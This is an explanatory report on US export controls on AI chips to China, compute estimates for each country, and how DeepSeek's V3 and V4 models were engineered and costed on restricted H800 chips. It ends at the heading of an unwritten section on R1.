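# Compute scarcity under US export controls and Chinese views on the scaling route to AGI

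## The chip restrictions and the case for scaling

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips that laboratories use to train the largest AI models. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many multiplications at once, and their dominant designer is the American company Nvidia. The restrictions bear on an older disagreement about how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. One view, the scaling route, holds that AGI will come mainly from training larger models of the present kind on more data and with more compute (the computing power used to train, test or run a model). A shortage of chips is a serious problem for a country if this view is right, but matters much less if it is wrong.

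Chinese labs have since built strong models with comparatively few chips, and commentators have drawn large conclusions from this. They often conflate the claim that Chinese labs became efficient with the claims that scarcity made them efficient and that efficiency can replace scale, but the first can be true even if the other two are false.

*Two Loops* (2026), a working paper of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, repeats the commission's definition of AGI as systems with capabilities as good as humans' or better. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean AI that is merely general-purpose, so a Chinese official who endorses it may not be endorsing what an American lab means by AGI.

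### What the rules removed

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first rule. It restricted only chips that exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit on the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and its new H100 exceeded both, so Nvidia slowed their links to other chips, left their arithmetic speed largely unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Over the following year, Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the analyst Aqib Zakaria tries to count every chip China could have obtained. He thinks the two chips were barely worse than the originals and blames the rule's poor design.

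BIS closed that gap in October 2023. The revised rule dropped the test of link speed and set a far lower ceiling on arithmetic. Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip with weak arithmetic and unusually fast memory. Nvidia's rated figures for the server versions of the three chips show what each rule took away:

| Chip | Peak 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Links between chips (gigabytes per second) | Sale to China |
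|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 900 | Barred from October 2022 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 900 | Until April 2025; allowed again from July 2025 |

Training speed depends mostly on how fast the chips do arithmetic. The links between chips matter when a lab spreads one model over many of them, because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results and sit idle when the exchange is slow. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, tends to be limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its own memory. This is because the chip must reread the model's parameters to produce each new word, but does relatively little arithmetic on them.

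The H800, designed to fit the 2022 rule, has less than half the H100's link speed but matches it on every other measure in the table. The H20, designed to fit the 2023 rule, has the full link speed but 85% less computing power. The industry calls both chips export-compliant, meaning they were cut down to fit the rules in force at the time, but they are good at nearly opposite things. ChinaTalk says the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for serving users.

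Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s in China before April 2025, when the Trump administration imposed a new licence requirement that halted sales. The administration reversed itself three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), but sales did not resume as before because by then Beijing was restricting H20 imports.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and better memory. A BIS rule published on 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the country, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity shipped to American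 customers.

On paper this was a big concession. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This roughly 6.7-fold reduction matches the H200's arithmetic advantage over the H20.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200-class chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD had asked to sell. The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported these figures from a congressional committee and warned that an approval is not a sale. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the whole Hopper generation of chips, which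 includes the H200. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld permission for large imports, and that several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Most of the Hong Kong stock must lie outside the quarter's sales, because 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would be $4,000 apiece, a small fraction of what an H200 costs.

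On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason. Nvidia had also pushed for permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips there, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Chinese companies could also rent access to chips abroad. The October 2023 rule forbade exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia, for example, that kept the chips and sold time on them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for chips then rose in China's neighbours, where operators built data centres to serve Chinese customers remotely. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have introduced worldwide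 licensing, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

BIS finally addressed rental on 16 November 2026, in a rule that took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is tiny next to a modern training cluster. It equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets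 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the remaining details. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need separate licences, with an exception for companies with American parents. Computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what a shopper or viewer sees next, can qualify for an exclusion. The scope of that exclusion is open to dispute because companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba run large commercial services and also train advanced models. BIS also maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of rental, although people have spent three years building businesses on it.

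The new rule's effect depends on enforcement, and the 90 days run into February 2027. The Chinese models that people cite as products of scarcity were developed before the new rule, when Chinese firms could buy H800 or H20 chips, or rent better ones in Johor.

### Why compute matters to the scaling route

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training tunes them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that the prediction error fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grew. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the result in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and wrote the error L as

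L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments. A regularity of this kind is a scaling law. Its practical value is that a lab can train a few small models, fit the curve, and forecast roughly how a much larger one will do before paying for it.

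The cost of a training run follows from the same two quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of many sub-networks work on each piece of text. For those models, the calculation includes only the active parameters, which are the ones used to process each token.

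Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their scaling law. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 might sustain 400 trillion operations per second in a real training run, so a thousand of them would need about 17 days. A thousand H20s, at 15% of the speed, would need nearly four months. A lab could also finish in 17 days with some 6,700 H20s, if it could get them, power them and keep them all busy. The restriction therefore makes training take more time, money and electricity, and the added amounts grow with the size of the run.

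Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, ten times Chinchilla's compute, spread evenly over parameters and data, lowers the predicted error only from about 1.94 to about 1.86. Believers in scaling argue that small drops in this error have repeatedly come with large gains in what models can do, and that the curve has held over many multiplications of compute. But the law covers only how well models predict text. The claim that falling error will keep increasing general ability until the result deserves the name AGI is a further conjecture, and it is the part that Chinese sceptics and believers disagree about.

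*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. A lab whose compute stood still for two years would have between a sixteenth and a twenty-fifth of what it needed to keep up with that trend. The paper attributes the growth in the performance of leading supercomputers about equally to more chips and faster chips, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. The export rules hinder both.

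The formula covers only a single successful run. Labs also do many small runs before the big one, to compare designs, test mixtures of data and see which ideas still work at a larger scale, and some runs fail. A lab with few chips tries fewer ideas, or tries them later, which may slow its research as much as the limit on its largest model does. David Feith, who argues for strict controls in a piece for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, lists three uses for compute: training larger models, running more experiments, and deploying the results.

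Deployment can use the most compute of the three. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. So once a model has processed three tokens for its users for every token it trained on, inference has used as much compute as the training run. A popular service reaches that point quickly. This is also why the rules of 2023 and 2025 had different effects. The H20's weak arithmetic slowed training but still allowed fairly good inference, and the halt in H20 sales in April 2025 then cut off the main legal foreign supply of new inference chips.

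### How much compute each country has

Nobody outside the companies and perhaps the intelligence agencies knows the actual figures. The public estimates appear to disagree mostly because they count different things.

Pilz and colleagues compiled data on over 500 large AI computing systems and found that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. They think the overall distribution is still representative, but Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their systems. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using data on such clusters from the research organisation Epoch AI, cautioned that the Chinese figures include only verified systems and are lower bounds.

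In a newer estimate based on customs records, Epoch AI finds that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*, October 2026 update). The estimate covers where chips are located, not who uses them, and it could miss smuggled chips because it relies on customs declarations.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organisations can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, in China or abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The worldwide total is perhaps 20 million. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. Of the 2.8 million, about 460,000 were imported legally, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and just over a million rented abroad. A colleague, Nick Corvino, separately estimated how much compute Chinese models would need for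 training and use, and also got roughly 2.8 million.

That is 14% of the world total, compared with Epoch AI's 10%. Without the rented chips, 1.8 million remain, or 9%, so the two estimates nearly agree about the chips inside China. They aren't fully independent, since ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI's data.

The estimate for smuggling is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, about 50% more than ChinaTalk's estimate, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers started with the nearly 300,000 alleged in indictments and press investigations, then scaled up to account for undetected cases. Much of the range comes from not knowing whether the authorities and journalists detect 10% of the trade or 80%. If the highest estimate is right,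 most of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025 was smuggled. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that smuggling accounts for 22% of China's compute in 2026 and remote rental for 24%, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint. ChinaTalk's median estimates imply 16% and 36%.

A Chinese H100-equivalent may also be worth less than an American one. The unit is based on the manufacturer's rated speed. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of compute in China on that measure, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* adds that rated speed may not reflect performance in practice. Nvidia will not service large clusters of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use chips rented overseas for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data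 over long distances. That last point seems weak, because chips in a data centre exchange data mainly with each other during training, so their distance from China matters little. Rules on taking Chinese data abroad seem a more plausible obstacle.

The estimates are uncertain, but their order of magnitude is fairly secure. Even at ChinaTalk's upper bound, China has less than a quarter of the world's AI compute. The scaling route also depends on how much compute one organisation can devote to one model. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute in all the chips ever smuggled into China is about what a single American lab, xAI, had at the time.

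### Three Chinese positions

Three positions recur among Chinese researchers and executives. Some accept the scaling route and want to follow it as far as the chips they can buy, rent or build will allow. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the US House select committee on China, names DeepSeek and Alibaba as companies that talk about trying to achieve AGI.

Others try to get more from each chip. They measure success by algorithmic efficiency, the capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, says that the restrictions forced Chinese developers to concentrate on different aspects of AI. Chan sees a similar emphasis on efficiency, adoption and AI in the physical world, but attributes it to scarce compute, scarce capital and Beijing's own priorities. This second position is compatible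 with the first, since a lab that doubles its efficiency can use the gain to build a more capable model as easily as a cheaper one.

Supporters of the third position pursue a non-scaling route to AGI. They expect it to come from systems modelled on the brain, or from embodied systems, which learn by acting in the world through a robotic or simulated body. A shortage of Nvidia chips is only an inconvenience to them, because they do not think larger language models would lead to AGI.

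## DeepSeek-V3: a large model trained on restricted chips

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model called V3. In the company's own tests, it performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of that year. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slowed chip-to-chip links that Nvidia sold in China until October 2023, and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. The figure became famous a month later, when the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

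DeepSeek published an unusual amount of detail about how it did this. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the model and its training, and Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain how the hardware shaped the design. Both papers come from DeepSeek, so almost every number below is the company's own, but readers can check several against each other.

For AI work, the H800 is worse than the unrestricted H100 only in having slower links to other chips. A technique therefore has to reduce traffic between chips to compensate for using H800s instead of H100s. Techniques that save memory or arithmetic help with a different problem, which is having few chips or little money.

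### Latent attention saves memory

A language model generates text one token at a time. For each new token, every attention layer computes how relevant each earlier token is. Each earlier token has a key, a list of numbers that the layer compares with the new token, and a value, a list of numbers that carries the content to pass on. The system stores these lists in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the chip has to reread it for every new token.

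V3's attention layers each have 128 heads, which make separate comparisons in parallel. Every head uses a key and a value of 128 numbers each, so an ordinary design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek instead uses multi-head latent attention, introduced in its previous model, V2. The layer multiplies its representation of the token by a learned matrix to compress it into 512 numbers, and stores those instead of the keys and values. Other learned matrices recover the keys and values when the layer needs them. The layer also stores 64 numbers that record the token's position, for a total of 576, or 57 times fewer than the ordinary design.

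V3 has 61 layers, so at two bytes per number the cache takes 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. Zhao and colleagues report the same figure and compare it with 327,680 bytes for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516,096 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The gap is only five- to sevenfold because those two models also save memory, by having several heads share keys and values. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs about 7 gigabytes and Llama about 52, and each chip has 80. DeepSeek says the compressed version performs about as well as ordinary attention.

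V3 also has a small extra module that predicts the token after next, and the main model checks the prediction as it continues. Between 80 and 90% of these predictions are correct, which lets V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast.

Both techniques reduce the cost of inference, and both would be just as useful on an H100.

### Fine-grained experts save computation

After attention, each layer passes the token through a feed-forward network, the part of a language model that usually holds most of its parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, the sub-networks, called experts, take its place, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V3's router gives every expert i a score

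s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i)

where u is the layer's current representation of the token, e_i is a learned vector that stands for the expert, and the sigmoid function turns their product into a number between 0 and 1. The layer runs the eight experts with the highest scores out of 256, weights their outputs by score, and adds the output of one shared expert that processes every token. All but the first three layers work like this. The model has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, on any one token.

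Earlier models of this kind had fewer and larger experts. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) argued for splitting them up. Suppose a layer has 16 experts and uses two for each token, which allows 120 pairs. If each expert is split into four smaller ones and the layer uses eight of the 64, the computation stays the same, but there are about 4.4 billion possible combinations. The split is meant to let each expert specialise more narrowly.

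Zhao and colleagues report that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes 394 billion, and Llama 3.1 405B takes 2,448 billion. V2 had 236 billion parameters and took 155 billion operations per token, so V3 is nearly three times the size of V2 but needs only 60% more computation per token.

This works in practice only if the experts get similar amounts of work. They are on different chips, so if the router keeps picking the same few experts, the other chips idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly avoids this by adding a small correction to each expert's score that affects only the router's choice of experts. After every training step, the system lowers the correction for overloaded experts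 and raises it for underused ones.

The mixture-of-experts design requires heavy traffic between chips, which is a serious drawback on H800s because their links are slow. All 671 billion parameters must fit in the chips' memory, and DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Every token's data has to go to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to come back. In exchange, the design saves arithmetic, which the H800 can do at full speed. This tradeoff makes sense for a lab that can't get many chips or wants a cheap run, though it would be odd if slow links were the lab's only problem.

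### 8-bit training saves computation and memory

In 2024, labs generally trained large models with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory, and Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H800, can multiply them twice as fast. Zhao and colleagues write that no open large model before V3 had been trained with 8-bit numbers.

V3's 8-bit format makes precision difficult to maintain. It uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits, which leaves only eight steps between one power of two and the next, and a narrow range. Standard practice is to rescale a whole table of numbers until its largest entry fits, but a single outlier can then shrink the small entries so much that they round to zero. DeepSeek rescales much smaller groups, of 128 numbers for a token's intermediate results and blocks of 128 by 128 for the model's parameters, so an outlier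 affects only its own group.

DeepSeek also had to work around the chip's imprecise addition. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and Hopper's 8-bit circuits keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to the chip's general-purpose cores after every 128 products and continued the addition there in 32 bits. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

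To test whether 8-bit training harmed the model, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens each. Their training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit versions, which is within the normal variation between runs. The doubling of speed from 8-bit arithmetic is a theoretical maximum, and V3 fell well short of it.

American labs with H100s could have made the same gains from 8-bit numbers and would have run into the same flaw in the circuits. 8-bit numbers also halve the traffic when the system sends tokens to their experts, which is the only benefit specific to the H800.

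### Working around the slow links

Each of DeepSeek's servers holds eight H800s connected by Nvidia's NVLink, and an InfiniBand network connects the servers. The cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second affected NVLink. Those figures count both directions, so an H800 can send 200 gigabytes per second over NVLink, or about 160 in practice. It can send 50 gigabytes per second over InfiniBand, or about 40 in practice.

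DeepSeek's most direct response to the cut was to train without tensor parallelism. This common method splits each multiplication among the chips in a server, which must then constantly exchange partial results over NVLink. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided it because it is inefficient at the H800's NVLink speed. But tensor parallelism also spreads the memory load, so DeepSeek had to reduce memory use on the chips in other ways. For instance, it discarded some intermediate results and recomputed them when needed, and it moved a spare running average of the parameters into the servers' ordinary memory.

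A second measure limits each token to four servers. If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, it would have to cross InfiniBand eight times. V3's router therefore ranks the servers by the sum of the two best expert scores in each, and picks experts only from the top four. The token crosses InfiniBand at most four times, and NVLink carries it to the right chips inside each server. Since NVLink is 3.2 times as fast, a token can reach an average of 3.2 experts per server without adding to the time InfiniBand takes. DeepSeek calculates that V3 could have used 13 experts per token instead of eight with the same communication overhead.

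Even so, communication took about as long as computation, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. A chip that finished one before starting the other would have spent about half its time waiting. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, to run both at once. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one small batch of text with the backward pass of another and cuts both into short pieces. While the tokens of one batch are in transit, the chip computes on the other.

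This hid nearly all the communication, but DeepSeek had to reserve 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, or 15%, for managing traffic. The chips also spent 2.06 seconds of every 19.9-second training step waiting for other stages of the pipeline.

Giving up tensor parallelism was clearly a response to the export rule. The four-server limit is less clearly one, because it reduces traffic over InfiniBand, which the rule did not slow. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight InfiniBand adapters in each server as compensation for the weak NVLink, but standard H100 servers have the same eight. On those servers NVLink is about nine times as fast as InfiniBand, so sending data across InfiniBand once and then distributing it over NVLink should help there too. V2 already had a similar limit. DualPipe is useful on any cluster where experts in different servers need to communicate, though it matters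 more to a lab without fast NVLink.

Software could not solve the whole problem. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, over InfiniBand, V3 could generate at most about 67 tokens per second for a user if communication between chips were the only delay. With Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 newer chips through links of 900 gigabytes per second, the limit would be about 1,200, even if computation took as long as communication. Both figures are idealised, and nobody has tested them. The US government has never allowed Nvidia to sell the GB200 in China.

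### Do the numbers add up?

V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters. The formula of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or between five and six times the compute of Chinchilla. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million H800-hours, which is about ten billion seconds. Dividing one by the other gives 327 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800's peak is 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers and half that with 16-bit numbers, so the chips ran at 17% of the first or 33% of the second.

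That estimate is slightly too low, for two reasons. About 124,000 of the hours went on later stages that processed other data, and the formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other in attention. Correcting for both gives the last row:

| Calculation | Operations per token (billion) | H800-hours (million) | Speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
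|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, all hours | 222 | 2.788 | 327 | 33% | 17% |
| Formula, main training stage only | 222 | 2.664 | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| With attention, main training stage only | 250 | 2.664 | 386 | 39% | 19% |

Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion operations per second on the cluster, nearly the same as the figure in the last row. They also report that it processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, processing 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, which matches the "less than two months" in the earlier report.

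DeepSeek's published figures are consistent with each other and physically plausible. Meta reported 38 to 43% of the 16-bit peak for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained with 16-bit arithmetic on H100s. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a paper on how far better algorithms can make up for a lack of compute, notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's training numbers. Anyone can confirm the model's size, because DeepSeek published its parameters, but outsiders can't confirm the number of training tokens or the GPU hours. But to conceal a run ten times as expensive, DeepSeek would have had to use far more data than it reported, or run its chips at about 4% of their 16-bit peak.

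Most of V3's saving in chip-hours came from its mixture-of-experts design. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times as many as V3, for what *Rethinking LLM Advancement* calls comparable or worse performance. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama needs 9.8 times as many operations per token, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in chip-hours. The 8-bit arithmetic and the work on communication seem to have got V3 to roughly the same share of peak speed that Meta reached with a simpler model on better-connected chips. That was still an achievement, because without it the H800s might have wasted much of what the sparse design saved.

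### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated the training cost by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main training stage took 2.664 million hours ($5.328 million). Extending the model to longer texts took 119,000 hours ($238,000), and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000 hours ($10,000). The total of $5.576 million is an estimate of what someone who already knew exactly what to do would pay to repeat the run on rented H800s.

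The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states directly below these figures that they exclude earlier research and experiments on the design, the algorithms and the data. These experiments could require a lot of computation. The larger of the two 8-bit tests, for example, used a model about the size of V2. At V2's 155 billion operations per token, training both an 8-bit and a 16-bit version on a trillion tokens would take about 8% as much computation as V3's main training stage. Post-training was cheap partly because DeepSeek used distillation, training V3 on outputs from an R1 model. The $5.6 million excludes the cost of making that model.

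The rental estimate also leaves out any failed attempts before the final run. DeepSeek reports that during the final run it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. The estimate also excludes salaries, data, and the price of machines that DeepSeek had to buy. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network of the type they built costs $4,390 per chip, or about $9 million for 2,048 chips, so the network alone would have cost more than the rental estimate.

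The highest well-known estimate came from SemiAnalysis, an American chip research firm. In *DeepSeek Debates* (January 2025), it put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. SemiAnalysis based this on its belief that DeepSeek, which shared machines with High-Flyer, had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips of various types. Outsiders can't verify that count. The estimate also covers the entire fleet, including chips used for research and for serving customers. SemiAnalysis accepted the figure of about $6 million as the price of the chip time for V3's main training stage.

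Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but they deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". This is rare first-hand evidence that the controls limited the size of a Chinese training cluster. It is somewhat hard to reconcile with a fleet of 50,000 chips, although they were describing one cluster and DeepSeek may have had others.

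Much of the public dispute came from comparing the $5.6 million for V3's training run with the billions that American companies spend in total, when the proper comparison is with a single American run. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a supporter of export controls, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If he is right, V3 was perhaps five or ten times cheaper to train than a comparable American model released several months earlier. This is impressive, but it doesn't mean that a frontier lab can operate on $6 million.

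### Sparse attention and the V4 models

The compute used to train V3 hints at what DeepSeek would work on next, which was handling long texts more efficiently. Extending the model to texts of up to 128,000 tokens took 119,000 chip-hours for only about 126 billion tokens of training, about five times as much per token as the main stage, where the texts were 4,000 tokens long. Part of the reason is that ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

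DeepSeek's answer, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), was sparse attention. A small component called the indexer first gives every earlier token s a score for its relevance to the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ_j w(t, j) × max(0, q(t, j) · k(s))

Here k(s) is a short learned description of the earlier token. The indexer has several heads j, each with its own query q(t, j) and weight w(t, j) for the current token. The full attention layer then processes only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. Near the end of a 128,000-token text, it can skip more than 98% of the earlier tokens.

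DeepSeek added the indexer to V3.1, an update of V3, rather than training a new model from scratch. It first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the scores of the existing attention layers. Then it switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 944 billion tokens, about 6% of V3's original total. In DeepSeek's tests, the result performed about as well as V3.1. On one independent test of reasoning over long texts, it scored four points higher. The indexer still has to score every earlier token. Each comparison takes little compute because the indexer uses few heads and 8-bit numbers, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. *IndexCache* (2026), a proposal to reuse the indexer's choices across layers, treats this scoring as a significant part of the compute that attention uses on long texts.

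DeepSeek also began using much more compute for post-training. V3's post-training used 0.2% of the model's total training chip-hours. For V3.2, the company reports using more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, the main stage. It blamed part of the weakness of openly available models on too little compute in post-training, and thought their gap to closed models was widening. Saving compute on long texts helps with post-training, because much of it now involves having the model write long chains of reasoning and rewarding the good ones.

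*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two larger steps in the same direction. In some layers, V4 merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one, and an indexer then picks the most relevant merged entries. In others, it merges 128 tokens at a time and attends to all the results. The two kinds of layer alternate, and both also attend to the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed to preserve recent details. DeepSeek estimates that, in a text of a million tokens, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token and 10% of its cache, while the smaller V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. By comparison, V3's cache for a million tokens would take up about 70 of an H800's 80 gigabytes.

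V4 also dropped the limit on how many servers a token's experts can be spread across. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups and starts computing on one group while the tokens for the next are still arriving. It found that communication within a layer takes less time than computation, so the system can tolerate slower links without losing speed. It advises chipmakers against adding link bandwidth beyond a certain ratio to computing speed. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, and it ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version in ordinary inference. The H800's slower links, a result of the 2022 rule, had become less important for models of this design, though a cluster of two thousand chips was still limited in its total computing power.

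DeepSeek has also used its greater efficiency to build a bigger model. The last column below applies the same formula as before:

| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Training tokens (trillion) | Approximate training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

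Training V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as training V3. On H800s running at V3's pace, that would be nearly 8 million chip-hours, or about $16 million at $2 per chip-hour. This estimate is rough because the architecture changed and the hardware probably did too. The run was less smooth than V3's. DeepSeek reports sudden jumps in the training error that kept returning after it went back to earlier saved versions of the model. It eventually found two techniques that suppressed the jumps, but says it does not fully understand why they work.

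V4-Flash and V4-Pro allow an unusually clean comparison between efficiency and scale because they share a design and were trained on nearly the same amount of text. Before post-training, V4-Flash beats V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests with about a third as many active parameters, which is a gain in efficiency. But on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, V3.2 scores 28.3, V4-Flash 30.1 and V4-Pro 55.2, so the better recipe added about two points and the larger model another 25. Size seems to matter less for some other abilities. V4-Flash roughly matches V4-Pro on reasoning tasks if it is allowed to reason for longer, which uses some of the compute it saves. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning is three to six months behind the frontier, based on a comparison with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

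The newest public figures that bear on cost are prices. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists V4-Pro at $3.48 and V4-Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Prices are only loose evidence of cost, because DeepSeek may accept thinner margins than its American rivals. But V4-Flash's price is less than a tenth of V4-Pro's, and margins are unlikely to explain much of that gap, since DeepSeek sells both models.

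## DeepSeek-R1 and the Chinese argument of 2025

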